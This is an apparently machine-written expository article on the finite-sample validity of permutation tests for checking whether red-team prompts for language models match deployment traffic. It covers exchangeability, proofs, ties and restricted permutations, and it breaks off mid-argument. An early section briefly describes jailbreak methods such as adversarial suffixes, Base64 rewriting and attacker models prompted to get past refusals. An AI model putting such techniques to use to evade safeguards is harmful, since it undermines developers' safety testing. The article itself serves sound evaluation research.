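# Finite-sample validity of permutation tests for whether red-team prompts match deployment traffic

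## What it means for red-team prompts to match deployment traffic

Before a company releases a large language model, it usually has people or other programs try to make the model misbehave, a practice called red teaming. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as structured testing that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Red-team prompts are the inputs that testers write, generate or select for this testing. Deployment traffic is the different stream of prompts and conversations that the model receives from its users after release.

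A permutation test checks whether two samples, such as red-team prompts and deployment traffic, could have come from the same source. It measures how different the samples are, repeatedly shuffles the prompts between them, and counts how often a shuffled split differs at least as much as the real one. If the pooled prompts are exchangeable, the test keeps the risk of a false alarm within a chosen limit at any sample size.

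Red-team prompts have several origins. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which a person or a "red model" starts from a harmful request and transforms it, for example by adding a suffix or rewriting it in Base64 (a scheme that encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes prompts from attacker models that the company instructed to get past its older models' refusals. It also describes difficult conversations from real use that the company's existing models had not handled well. Some red-team prompts therefore come from deployment traffic, but they are not a typical sample of it.

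"Traffic" also needs a definition. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled user messages uniformly from ChatGPT conversations and kept each conversation up to the sampled message. They used only data from users who allow it to be used to improve models, and they excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees, API traffic and conversations with file attachments. Prompts that match this sample match only that part of the traffic, and they may look nothing like what the same model receives through a company's product built on it.

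### Provoking failures and counting them

Whether red-team prompts should resemble deployment traffic depends on what the test is for. Williams and colleagues separate two goals of testing before release. One is to see how the model behaves under stress, in situations that almost never come up in use. The other is to learn what kinds of misbehavior users will meet, and how often.

A stress test is less effective if its prompts match deployment traffic, because typical conversations rarely trigger rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A tester who replays a million typical conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. It makes more sense to write prompts that are far more dangerous than average traffic. If one of them causes a failure, it shows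 that the model can fail in that way, mostly regardless of where the prompt came from.

Counting failures is different, because a failure rate depends on the population of prompts it is measured over. Suppose a model fails on 200 of 500 red-team prompts, or 40%. If prompts of that kind make up one in 10,000 of the prompts in traffic, and the model never fails on anything else, then users see a failure 0.004% of the time. If the model also failed on 1% of long, ordinary conversations that no tester thought to try, the red-team failure rate would still be 40%, but users would see failures far more often. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own difficult prompts, saying that error rates on them do not represent average production traffic.

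*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the general argument. Let Q be the distribution that the test prompts come from and P the distribution of deployment traffic. Let h(x) equal 1 if the model responds harmfully to prompt x, and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is then E_Q[h], the average of h under Q, in testing and E_P[h] in deployment. Zero failures on a large sample from Q is good evidence that E_Q[h] is small, but it does not bound E_P[h], because the prompts that cause harm could be almost absent from Q and make up almost all of P. To infer E_P[h] from E_Q[h], an evaluator has to assume something that links the two distributions. Kaur calls the requirement that test inputs represent deployment "distributional validity".

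Evaluators of ordinary benchmarks face the same choice. NIST AI 800-3 (2026) defines one accuracy for the fixed list of questions in a benchmark and another for the larger population of similar questions.

Red teaming used to be mostly a form of stress testing. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that testers once wanted qualitative information from it, such as which attacks work, but now increasingly report attack success rates, the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. They argue that such a rate estimates a population quantity, which is undefined until someone specifies a distribution over harmful prompts. Anyone who reads an attack success rate as a forecast of failures in deployment is assuming, usually without saying so, that users' harmful prompts follow that distribution.

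### Four meanings of a match

The claim that red-team prompts "match" traffic can mean at least four things.

In the strictest sense, red-team prompts match deployment traffic when they have the same distribution as all traffic, Q = P. Prompts that an evaluator draws uniformly from recent logs can come close to this, but prompts that experts write by hand almost certainly won't, since most users ask for help with an email or some code.

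It is more natural to compare red-team prompts with the adversarial part of traffic. Traffic is a mixture, P = (1 − π)P_ord + πP_adv, where P_ord is the distribution of ordinary prompts, P_adv is the distribution of attacks and attempted misuse, and π is the adversarial share. A match then means Q = P_adv. Kaur points out that an adversarial benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary use and still closely resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Under this definition, however, someone has to decide which conversations count as adversarial, and that decision becomes part of the hypothesis. The evaluator also needs to know π and the failure rate on ordinary prompts to convert a failure rate on attacks into one for the whole service.

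Prompts can also match after correction for a known selection rule. Suppose a team keeps every conversation that a safety filter flags and one in every hundred of the rest. If the filter flags 1% of traffic, flagged conversations make up about half of the team's collection, so Q differs from P. But the team knows that Q(x) is proportional to w(x)P(x), where the selection weight w(x) is 1 for a flagged conversation and 0.01 for any other. The prompts match in this sense if the weights explain the whole difference between Q and P, and a permutation test can incorporate such weights. Hand-written prompts have no such weights because nobody sampled them from traffic.

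Finally, an evaluator may care only that the failure rates E_Q[h] and E_P[h] differ by less than some tolerance δ, even if the prompts differ in topic, length and style. This is the loosest of the four meanings and probably the closest to what a company wants to know before a release. But h depends on the model and on whoever judges the answers, so rates that agree for one model or judge may not agree for another. Suppose a model fails on 2% of red-team prompts, all of them medical, and on 2% of traffic, all of it about coding. If the developer fixes the medical failures, the red-team rate drops to zero while the rate in traffic stays at 2%. This can't happen if Q = P, because the two failure rates are then equal for every model and every judge.

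### The two-sample hypothesis and its test

A two-sample test starts from the strictest meaning. Call the red-team prompts X₁, …, Xₘ, from distribution Q, and the traffic prompts Y₁, …, Yₙ, from distribution P. The null hypothesis, which the test assumes until the data speak against it, and the alternative are

H₀: Q = P  against  H₁: Q ≠ P.

For a match with the adversarial part of traffic, P_adv replaces P, and the Y's are only adversarial conversations. Testing whether failure rates agree requires an equivalence test instead. Its null hypothesis is that the rates differ by more than the tolerance, so rejecting it supports a match.

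To measure the difference between two samples of prompts, we first have to convert the text into numbers. The crudest way is to count words or characters. Another is to have a person or a classifier give each prompt a category label, such as "medical question" or "request for malware", and compare the share of each label in the two samples. TF-IDF, one of the two methods in Kaur, represents a prompt by its word counts and gives more weight to words that few other prompts contain. The other method is an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. All of these conversions lose information. For example, two samples can have identical category shares even if their wording is obviously different.

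A test statistic T summarizes the difference between the two samples as a single number, with larger values indicating a larger difference. A simple choice is the absolute difference between the average prompt lengths in the two samples. The p-value of the permutation test is the fraction of all reorderings of the pooled prompts, including the original order, for which T is at least as large as the observed value.

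Suppose three red-team prompts have 40, 55 and 60 words, and three prompts from traffic have 8, 12 and 20. The averages differ by about 38 words. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six prompts are labeled "red-team", and only two of them, the real split and the same split with the labels swapped, give a difference that large. So p = 2/20 = 0.1. An evaluator who rejects the null hypothesis at p ≤ 0.05 would not reject it here, even though the shortest red-team prompt is twice as long as the longest traffic prompt, because six prompts are too few. With four prompts on each side, and every red-team prompt still longer than every traffic prompt, the p-value would be 2/70, or about 0.03.

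The cutoff, here 0.05, is the test's level α. The false-alarm rate (Type I error rate) is the probability that the test rejects a true null hypothesis. A p-value is valid if, under the null hypothesis, its probability of being at or below α is at most α, for every α between 0 and 1 (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022, *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*). Finite-sample validity means that this holds at every sample size. Many standard tests are only approximately valid. The approximation improves as the samples grow, but with 50 hand-written prompts it is hard to know how good it is.

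A permutation test is also valid with any test statistic, as *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out in connecting permutation tests with conformal prediction. An evaluator can use word counts or a large neural network and still control the false-alarm rate, as long as the statistic is computed the same way on the reordered data as on the original.

The choice of statistic affects power, the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false in some stated way. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) advises choosing a statistic that captures the deviations one expects. If red-team prompts and traffic differ in subject but have the same distribution of lengths, and the draws are independent, a test on average length will reject with probability at most α, however many prompts the evaluator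 collects.

### Exchangeability

The guarantee assumes that the pooled prompts, treated as random variables Z₁, …, Z_N, are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. For example, if we record only whether each of two prompts asks for something harmful, the pair is exchangeable if "harmless, then harmful" is as probable as "harmful, then harmless".

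Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence is a product of one factor per prompt, and a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. So if evaluators draw the red-team prompts and the traffic sample independently, and Q = P, the pooled prompts are exchangeable.

The converse fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two variables, which fits the two coded prompts:

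| | Second prompt harmless (0) | Second prompt harmful (1) |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt harmless (0) | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| First prompt harmful (1) | 3/8 | 1/8 |

The two outcomes with exactly one harmful prompt have the same probability, so the pair is exchangeable. The prompts are not independent, because each is harmful with probability 1/2, but the probability that the second is harmful falls to 1/4 if the first is. In a more practical case, an evaluator draws conversations at random from a log without replacement. Each draw changes what is left, so the draws are not independent, but every order of the same conversations is equally likely.

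*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains that exchangeable variables all share one distribution. However, three or more prompts can share a distribution without being exchangeable. Suppose each of three prompts is harmful with probability 1/2. The second is a paraphrase of the first, so the two always agree, and the third is drawn independently. The pattern harmful, harmful, harmless then has probability 1/4, but reordering it to harmful, harmless, harmful gives a pattern with probability zero.

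The permutation test examines whether the pooled prompts are exchangeable, which requires more than Q = P. Red-team prompts often come in families of paraphrases, and an adaptive attacker chooses each prompt based on the model's earlier answers. In either case, Q = P can hold for each prompt individually even though the pooled prompts are not exchangeable, and the test may then produce false alarms more often than α allows.

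## Why the ordinary permutation test is exact in small samples

The permutation test's guarantee dates to 1935, when Ronald Fisher justified this kind of calculation by the random assignment of treatments in an experiment. Two years later, Edwin Pitman extended it to samples drawn from populations without random assignment. Comparisons of red-team prompts with deployment traffic usually have to rely on Pitman's argument.

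### From random assignment to random sampling

In *The Design of Experiments*, Fisher reanalyzed Charles Darwin's comparison of cross-fertilized and self-fertilized maize. Darwin grew 15 pairs of plants, each pair in the same pot, and measured their heights. The differences, in eighths of an inch, added up to 314 in favor of the cross-fertilized plants. If fertilization has no effect on height and a coin toss decided which plant of each pair got which spot in the pot, each difference was as likely to be negative as positive. There are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways to put plus and minus signs on the 15 differences. Fisher found that 863 of them give a total of 314 or more and another 863 give −314 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 5.3%. The usual t-test, which assumes normally distributed differences, gave 5.0%.

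The coin toss matters because one side of the greenhouse might get more light. With a separate toss for each pair, the light is as likely to favor one kind of plant as the other, and the 32,768 possibilities already account for that. If a single toss had put every cross-fertilized plant on the sunny side, the extra light would have looked like an effect of fertilization. Darwin did not randomize, which Fisher considered the one flaw in his procedure.

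Fisher treated the count mainly as a check on the t-test, which is quicker and works well for plant heights. The distribution of prompts has no comparable standard formula, so the permutation test is more than a check here.

A comparison between nationalities cannot rely on random assignment. Berry et al. (2014), in *A Chronicle of Permutation Statistical Methods*, describe how Fisher approached one in 1936. He imagined writing the heights of 100 Frenchmen and 100 Englishmen on cards, shuffling the cards and dealing them into two piles of 100. In 1937, Pitman published a general two-sample test that assumes nothing about the shape of the population. Pitman gives the central step in *Notes on Non-Parametric Statistical Inference*. If two samples of sizes m and n come from the same population, drawing them separately gives the same probabilities as drawing m + n values at once and splitting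 them at random. Random sampling therefore justifies the same shuffling as random assignment does.

The calculation can be the same whether or not anyone randomized the data, but the justification differs. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, reserve "randomization test" for a test whose validity comes from a physical act of randomization. "Permutation test" describes only how the p-value is calculated, so a test can be both. When nobody randomized anything, they call the test a "quasi-randomization test", which is valid only if the observations really are exchangeable. Two groups that look comparable in every way anyone has checked may still differ in a way nobody has thought of.

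Zhang and Zhao's example is a trial in a Melbourne hospital that withdrew weekend health services from six wards, one each month, in a random order. They tested whether this affected how long patients stayed, using a simple difference in averages. Shuffling the order of the wards, which the trial had actually randomized, gave p = 0.083. Shuffling which ward each patient had visited gave a p-value of zero to four decimal places, but the wards had different specialties, so their patients were not interchangeable. With this second method, the 90% confidence interval for the effect, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.30 to 0.42 before Zhang and Zhao adjusted the statistic for the ward and 0.04 to 0.19 after. The intervals from the randomization test were wider, but they overlapped each other.

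Like those patients, prompts are usually not assigned to their groups at random, because employees write the red-team prompts and users write the deployment prompts. An evaluator can draw the traffic sample at random from a log, but this does not randomize the red-team prompts. The evaluator still has to assume that, if the hypothesis of a match is true, the red-team prompts behave like further random draws from the same source.

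There is an exception when a random draw splits one pool into the two sets. Suppose a company takes 1,000 conversations from its logs, and a computer randomly assigns 500 to the red team and keeps the other 500 as the traffic sample. The two sets then differ only by chance, so testing them immediately would reveal little except a software bug. But if the company then runs the red team's 500 through a tool that removes names and addresses, an evaluator can test whether the tool changed anything that the statistic measures. This is a true randomization test. Because the computer chose at random, the test is valid however the company assembled the pool, even if it contains 40 messages from one user or many copies of one template. The conclusion covers those 1,000 conversations, and extending it to all traffic requires a further assumption about how the company sampled the pool.

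Fisher's tea-tasting experiment has the same protection. A woman tries to identify which four of eight cups had the milk poured in first. Hemerik and Goeman (2019) explain in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation tests* that she may have a favorite pattern of guesses. If she can't taste the difference, her chance of getting every cup right is still 1/70, because the experimenter chose one of the 70 possible orders at random.

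### The proof

Let Z = (Z₁, …, Z_N) be the pooled prompts, where the first m are red-team prompts, the other n are deployment traffic, and N = m + n. Suppose the statistic T depends only on which prompts are in each group, as a difference in average length does. Then the pool can be split in K = N!/(m!n!) ways that could give different values of T.

1. Suppose we learn which N prompts are in the pool but not which position each one had. By exchangeability, every ordering of these prompts is equally likely. Each split corresponds to the same number of orderings, m!n!, so each split has probability 1/K.

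2. Calculate T for all K splits. The resulting list depends only on the unordered pool. The observed value of T is one entry in the list, and every entry had the same chance of being the observed one.

3. Sort the list from largest to smallest. If there are no ties, the entry in place j has the p-value j/K, because exactly j entries are at least as large. The p-value is at or below α only in the first ⌊αK⌋ places, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The probability of this is ⌊αK⌋/K, which is at most α.

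4. With ties, every entry in a tied group gets the p-value of the last place in that group. Ties can therefore raise p-values but never lower them, and the probability in step 3 is still at most α.

5. Since the bound holds for every possible pool, it also holds on average over all the pools that the evaluator might have drawn.

These steps don't require a large N or any knowledge of how users write. By contrast, many tests take their cutoff from the distribution that T approaches as the samples grow. Kim (2019), in *Comparing a Large Number of Multivariate Distributions*, examines this approach for a statistic built from the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions computed from similarities within and between samples. The limiting distribution of that statistic can depend on infinitely many unknown quantities. Even with all of them known, a test using this cutoff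 could reject too often or too rarely at realistic sample sizes, so Kim uses permutations instead.

The proof also establishes slightly more than validity requires, because the guarantee holds conditionally on the unordered data, as Ramdas and colleagues note. If a pool contains one 5,000-word prompt, for example, the false-alarm rate is at most α for that particular pool, not just on average across pools.

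Step 2 requires that we get the same list of splits whichever split we start from. This is true for the full set of permutations, but it can fail if the evaluator tries only some of them.

### All 20 splits of six prompts

Suppose three red-team prompts have 42, 38 and 35 words, and three traffic prompts have 12, 20 and 30. The evaluator decided in advance to test whether red-team prompts are longer, so T is the average length of the red-team prompts minus the average length of the traffic prompts. The test is one-sided because only a difference in that direction counts. The observed value of T is 38.3 − 20.7 = 17.7 words, after rounding.

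Six prompts again have 6!/(3!3!) = 20 splits. One split keeps all three real red-team prompts in the red-team group, nine replace one of them with a traffic prompt (three choices of which to drop times three of which to add), nine replace two, and one replaces all three. Each row of the table contains two splits, the one shown and the one with the labels swapped, for which T has the opposite sign.

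| Labeled red-team | Labeled traffic | T | p-value | p-value with labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 38, 42 | 12, 20, 30 | 17.7 | 1/20 | 20/20 |
| 30, 38, 42 | 12, 20, 35 | 14.3 | 2/20 | 19/20 |
| 30, 35, 42 | 12, 20, 38 | 12.3 | 3/20 | 18/20 |
| 30, 35, 38 | 12, 20, 42 | 9.7 | 4/20 | 17/20 |
| 20, 38, 42 | 12, 30, 35 | 7.7 | 5/20 | 16/20 |
| 20, 35, 42 | 12, 30, 38 | 5.7 | 6/20 | 15/20 |
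| 20, 35, 38 | 12, 30, 42 | 3.0 | 7/20 | 14/20 |
| 12, 38, 42 | 20, 30, 35 | 2.3 | 9/20 | 13/20 |
| 20, 30, 42 | 12, 35, 38 | 2.3 | 9/20 | 13/20 |
| 12, 35, 42 | 20, 30, 38 | 0.3 | 10/20 | 11/20 |

The real split is in the first row, and no other split has a T as large, so p = 1/20. p cannot be smaller, because the count always includes the real split. If the pooled prompts are exchangeable, each of the 20 splits had a 5% chance of being the real one. A test that rejects at p ≤ 0.05 therefore has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%.

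With three prompts on each side, an evaluator cannot reject at the 0.01 level, however different the prompts are. Four prompts against five would be enough, because there are 126 possible splits and the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. Pitman compares four numbers with five and finds that the actual split has the fifth-largest absolute difference in averages, so the p-value is 5/126, or about 0.04.

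### Ties and the gap below α

Two splits in the table have T = 2.3, so both have a p-value of 9/20 and no split has a p-value of 8/20. An evaluator who rejected at p ≤ 0.40 would have a false-alarm rate of only 7/20, or 35%. A test whose false-alarm rate is below its level is called conservative. It is still valid, but it loses some power.

The p-value counts splits whose T equals the observed value as well as those whose T is larger. If it counted only the larger ones, the real split in the table would have p = 0. The p-value would even be zero whenever every prompt had the same length, because every split would tie.

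Coarse statistics produce many ties. Suppose an evaluator has four red-team prompts and four traffic prompts, and a reviewer marks four of the eight as harmful without seeing which group they come from. The number of harmful prompts in the red-team group then has the same distribution as the number of correct cups in the tea experiment:

| Harmful prompts in the red-team group | Number of splits | One-sided p-value |
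|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/70 (1.4%) |
| 3 | 16 | 17/70 (24.3%) |
| 2 | 36 | 53/70 (75.7%) |
| 1 | 16 | 69/70 (98.6%) |
| 0 | 1 | 70/70 (100%) |

Hemerik and Goeman call a level attainable if the test's false-alarm rate can equal it exactly. The nominal 5% level is not attainable here. The test rejects only when all four harmful prompts are in the red-team group, so its actual false-alarm rate is 1.4%.

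Randomized rejection closes this gap. The evaluator always rejects with four harmful red-team prompts, and with three rejects with some probability γ. To reach 5%, γ has to satisfy 1/70 + γ × 16/70 = 0.05, which gives γ ≈ 0.156. The general version draws a random number U, uniform between 0 and 1, and uses the p-value

(number of splits with larger T + U × number of splits with equal T, including the real one) / K.

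The splits tied with the real one span a range of p-values, and U determines a random point in that range. The resulting p-value is exactly uniform between 0 and 1 when the pooled prompts are exchangeable. But two evaluators with the same prompts and statistic can reach opposite conclusions because they drew different values of U. Pitman instead counts such borderline cases as not significant and accepts a lower false-alarm rate. This seems the better choice for a safety report that other people need to reproduce. A finer statistic, such as a harm score from 0 to 100, also avoids most ties.

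### Sampling the reorderings

With 50 prompts on each side there are about 10²⁹ splits, too many for any computer to list. Evaluators therefore take a random sample of B reorderings, which is called a Monte Carlo test. Let b be the number of these whose T is at least as large as the observed value. The p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

The same argument gives the formula. Given the unordered pool, the observed order of the prompts is uniformly random, and the computer independently draws B more orderings the same way. The observed statistic T₀ and the simulated ones T₁, …, T_B are therefore B + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. If there are no ties, T₀ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to B + 1. Its rank, counting from the largest, is 1 + b, so p is at or below α with probability ⌊α(B + 1)⌋/(B + 1), which is at most α. Ties can only make p larger. The added 1 counts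 the observed ordering, and *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) points out that the formula becomes a plain fraction once that ordering is listed with the simulated ones.

The ratio b/B is an unbiased estimate of the p-value from the full list, but it is not a valid p-value, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. Under the null hypothesis, T₀ is the largest of the B + 1 values with probability 1/(B + 1). When that happens, b/B = 0 and the test rejects at every significance level. With B = 1,000 this occurs about once in a thousand tests, so the false-alarm rate can't fall below about 0.1%, however small a significance level the evaluator chooses.

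More generally, when there are no ties, the false-alarm rate of b/B is (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1). For B = 1,000, this is 5.1% at a nominal 5%, which hardly matters, but 0.2% at a nominal 0.1%, which is twice the intended rate. The error becomes serious with many tests. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations for each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them will have a "p-value" of zero. The usual corrections for multiple testing multiply p-values by some factor, so they leave these zeros unchanged. An evaluator who compares red-team prompts with traffic on thousands of separate words could make the same mistake.

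If the random draws can repeat a split or include the original one, the formula with the added 1 is slightly conservative. Phipson and Smyth calculate that it overstates a p-value of 0.05 by about 2% when there are 1,000 other possible values of the statistic. The effect is negligible with 10²⁹ splits. B = 999 is convenient because 0.05 × 1,000 is a whole number, so none of the 5% is lost to rounding. The evaluator should fix B in advance and run the test once, because repeating it with new random reorderings until p drops below 0.05 would break the guarantee.

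### Statistics that learn from the prompts

Instead of comparing average lengths, an evaluator might train a classifier, a program that predicts from a prompt's text whether it comes from the red team or from traffic. If the classifier can separate the groups well, they differ. But the proof assumes that T is the same function for every ordering, so Ramdas and colleagues require the evaluator to specify the statistic beforehand. If the evaluator builds T using the real labels and then applies it to shuffled labels, the real ordering tends to score higher even when the groups don't differ.

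Using the real split to choose even the direction of the test can make the test invalid. Suppose the evaluator of the six prompts first checks which group has longer prompts on average and then runs a one-sided test in that direction. The p-value is then 1/20 whenever the three longest prompts are all in the same group. Under the null hypothesis this has probability 2/20, so the false-alarm rate at the 5% level is 10%. The evaluator can fix the test by choosing the direction again for every split. T then becomes the absolute difference, and the real split gets the correct p-value of 2/20.

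A classifier can learn much more than one bit from the labels. Suppose it memorizes the labels of all six prompts, scoring each red-team prompt 1 and each traffic prompt 0, and the evaluator keeps these scores fixed for every split. Let T be the difference between the groups' average scores. T equals 1 for the real split and at most 1/3 for any other, so p = 1/20. This happens every time, even if all the prompts come from the same source, so the false-alarm rate at the 5% level is 100%. If the evaluator instead retrained it for each split, the classifier would memorize each set of labels equally well. T would then be 1 for all 20 splits, and p would be 1.

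The evaluator can keep the guarantee by training the classifier on some of the prompts, freezing it, and running the permutation test on the rest. If the whole collection is exchangeable, the remaining prompts are still exchangeable conditional on the training prompts, so the proof applies to them. This leaves a smaller sample for the test. The evaluator can also use an embedding model that someone else trained earlier, provided that its training data did not include the prompts under test. A company's own safety classifier could easily violate this condition. If the company trained it on the same red-team prompts, it may give them high scores because they were in its training data, even if new prompts from the same source would score no higher than traffic.

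The evaluator can also fit parts of the statistic, such as TF-IDF word weights or topic clusters, to the pooled prompts without using the labels. If the fit doesn't depend on the order of the prompts, it is the same for every split, so the evaluator needs to compute it only once. Some training methods are sensitive to order, so if a file lists all the red-team prompts first, the fit can depend on the labels. Shuffling the file before training solves this.

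The remaining option is to use all the prompts and labels but refit everything for every reordering, including any choice that depended on the labels, such as which words to use as features or which of several tests to report. Zhao and Feng (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions*, use this method to detect whether and when the distribution of a sequence of measurements changes. They have one statistic for small changes in many variables and another for large changes in a few, and they don't know in advance which will work better. Because their large-sample approximations were noticeably off at moderate sample sizes, they reorder the observations at random, repeat the whole search for a change each time, and calculate the p-value using the formula with the added 1. To combine the two statistics, they rank each one among the same B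 + 1 orderings, including the original, and apply the same combining rule to every ordering.

An evaluator could compare red-team prompts with deployment traffic by prompt length, by vocabulary and with a classifier. Reporting only the smallest of the three p-values would normally cause too many false alarms. But the evaluator can use that smallest p-value as the test statistic, with smaller values counting as stronger evidence, if they recalculate it for every reordering. The main obstacle is computing time, because 999 reorderings plus the original order require training the classifier 1,000 times. That is easy for a simple model on top of fixed embeddings, but rarely practical for a large neural network.

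## Restricted and unequally weighted permutations of exchangeable data

The proof for the ordinary test relies on using every split of the pool, or on drawing splits at random with equal probability. An evaluator might instead shuffle prompts only within each language, so that a difference in language doesn't hide other differences. To reduce computing time, *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing* (2025) replaces the N! orderings of the pool with a much smaller, fixed set of single swaps. An analyst can also keep all the permutations but draw some more often than others. The usual p-value is valid for only some of these choices.

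### Subgroups

A set of permutations is a subgroup if it includes the permutation that leaves the data unchanged, the inverse of each of its permutations, and the result of applying any two of them in a row.

Shuffling within languages meets these conditions, since two such shuffles in a row are also a shuffle within languages. Suppose a pool has three red-team and three traffic prompts in English, and two of each in Spanish. Restricting shuffles to prompts in the same language leaves 20 × 6 = 120 splits instead of 252. Rotations, which move every prompt the same number of places down the file and return prompts that pass the end to the top, are another subgroup.

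The usual p-value is valid on a subgroup because the list of reordered data sets is the same whichever of them we start from. If we apply one permutation g from the subgroup G and then each member of G in turn, every result is in G, and no two are the same because g can be undone. The results therefore make up all of G, which *Exact testing with random permutations* writes as Gg = G. Given the list, the observed order is equally likely to be any entry, so the ranking argument applies as before. The argument also applies to random draws from a subgroup, if they are uniform and the p-value includes the added 1.

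The test is valid if the permutations in the subgroup leave the distribution of the data unchanged, which is a weaker condition than full exchangeability. The within-language test is therefore valid even if the red team writes in Spanish more often than users do, as long as the prompts in each language are exchangeable.

### Three permutations of four prompts

Ramdas and colleagues give a small example of a set that is not a subgroup. In terms of prompts, suppose positions 1 and 2 of a file hold red-team prompts and positions 3 and 4 hold traffic. Each prompt has a harm score, and the four scores are independent draws from one normal distribution, so the null hypothesis is true. T is the sum of the scores in positions 1 and 2. The analyst uses only three permutations:

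- leave the file alone;
- swap positions 1 and 3, and also 2 and 4;
- swap positions 1 and 4, and also 2 and 3.

Both swaps put the two traffic prompts into the red-team positions. If the red-team prompts have the higher total, only the original order has a T that large, and p = 1/3. Otherwise all three orders have a T at least as large as the original's, and p = 1. By symmetry, each case happens half the time. A test at level 1/3 therefore has a false-alarm rate of 1/2.

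The set is not a subgroup because applying both swaps in a row exchanges position 1 with 2 and position 3 with 4, and the set lacks this permutation. Adding it would fix the test. It leaves T unchanged, so p would be 2/4 when the red-team prompts have the higher total. This happens with probability 1/2, which is valid for a p-value of 1/2.

To see what goes wrong without it, call the prompts a, b, c and d and compare the lists that different observed orders produce:

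| Observed order | Other orders on the list | Order missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| abcd | cdab, dcba | badc |
| badc | dcba, cdab | abcd |
| cdab | abcd, badc | dcba |
| dcba | badc, abcd | cdab |

Every observed order produces a different list. If the list consists of abcd, cdab and dcba, in any sequence, the observed order must have been abcd, because starting from either of the others would have produced badc. The ranking argument fails here because it requires that, given the list, each of the three is equally likely to have been the observed order.

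### Balanced splits, reversed pairs and nearby swaps

People have also made this mistake with sets that look much more sensible, such as the balanced permutations, in which each shuffled group contains exactly half of each original group. Ramdas and colleagues cite a 2009 analysis in which Southworth, Kim and Owen found that the resulting test can produce far too many false alarms, particularly at low significance levels. The restriction is meant to increase power by leaving out shuffled splits that resemble the real one, since these would also show some of the real difference.

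Suppose eight prompts have harm scores from 1 to 8, with four prompts in each group, and T is the total score of the red-team group. Of the 70 splits, 36 are balanced relative to the real one. If the real red-team scores are 5, 6, 7 and 8, or 4, 6, 7 and 8, every balanced split has a smaller total and p = 0. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of getting one of these two sets is 2/70, or 2.9%, so the test rejects at least that often even at the 0.1% level. Adding the real split to the list raises the p-value in those two cases to 1/37, or 2.7%, which is still below the 2.9% probability of getting it.

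An analyst can make a random sample of permutations more even by following each draw with the same ordering reversed. Each permutation is uniformly random by itself, but the two in a pair are related. Ramdas and colleagues take one such pair and let T be the sum of the first and last values in the file. Reversing the order doesn't change this sum, so both permutations give the same T. With n observations, p = 1/3 with probability 1/2 − 1/(n(n − 1)). For n = 10 this is about 49%, but a valid p-value would be 1/3 or less at most a third of the time.

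An evaluator might also let scores move only between prompts on similar subjects. But two prompts that each resemble a third may not resemble each other. A prompt about locks may resemble one about burglary, which may resemble one about insurance fraud, though locks and insurance fraud have little in common. Two permitted moves in a row can therefore make a forbidden one. Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, construct an extreme case. In terms of prompts, one of 100 is similar to all the others, and no other two are similar. The only permitted changes are to swap that prompt's score with one of the other 99. The example uses an artificial statistic, the product of all the pairwise differences between scores, which changes sign whenever two scores trade places. Half the time the observed value is positive, all 99 swaps make it negative, and p = 1/100.

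### A random reference permutation

The correction is to draw one more permutation at random and compose the others with its inverse. Hemerik and Goeman proposed this for arbitrary subsets in *Exact testing with random permutations*, and Ramdas and colleagues extended it to unequal weights.

Let X be the pooled data in their observed order and σX the data after permutation σ. Let q be any probability distribution over permutations, with q(σ) the weight of σ. The analyst has to choose both q and the statistic T without looking at the order of the data. Theorem 1 of Ramdas and colleagues draws a reference permutation σ₀ from q and defines

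P = Σ_σ q(σ) · 1{T(σσ₀⁻¹X) ≥ T(X)}.

Here σσ₀⁻¹X means we undo σ₀ and then apply σ, and 1{…} is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. By the theorem, if X is exchangeable, P is a valid p-value for every q.

Theorem 2 is the version for random sampling. The analyst draws σ₀, σ₁, …, σ_M independently from q, and

P = (1 + Σ_m 1{T(σ_mσ₀⁻¹X) ≥ T(X)}) / (1 + M),

where m runs from 1 to M. This is valid too. If q is uniform over a subgroup, undoing σ₀ makes no difference, because σσ₀⁻¹ runs over the same subgroup, and both formulas reduce to the familiar ones. When q is not uniform, the reference draw is essential, as *When Do Generalized Permutation Tests Achieve Optimal Power?* (2026) emphasizes.

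With the reference, we can no longer tell which order was observed in the four-prompt example. Suppose the list is again abcd, cdab and dcba. We can still tell that the analyst started from abcd, but the starting point is now σ₀⁻¹X instead of X, so X is the result of applying σ₀ to abcd. Since σ₀ is equally likely to be any of the three permutations, X is equally likely to be any of the three orders.

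The general proof uses an inequality from Harrison (2010), in *Conservative Hypothesis Tests and Confidence Intervals using Importance Sampling*. Harrison was correcting p-values that come from simulating the wrong distribution and reweighting the results. The inequality itself involves no probability. Take any numbers t₁, …, t_N with nonnegative weights w₁, …, w_N, and give each number a score equal to the total weight of all the numbers at least as large as it, including itself. Then the numbers whose scores are at most α have a total weight of at most α:

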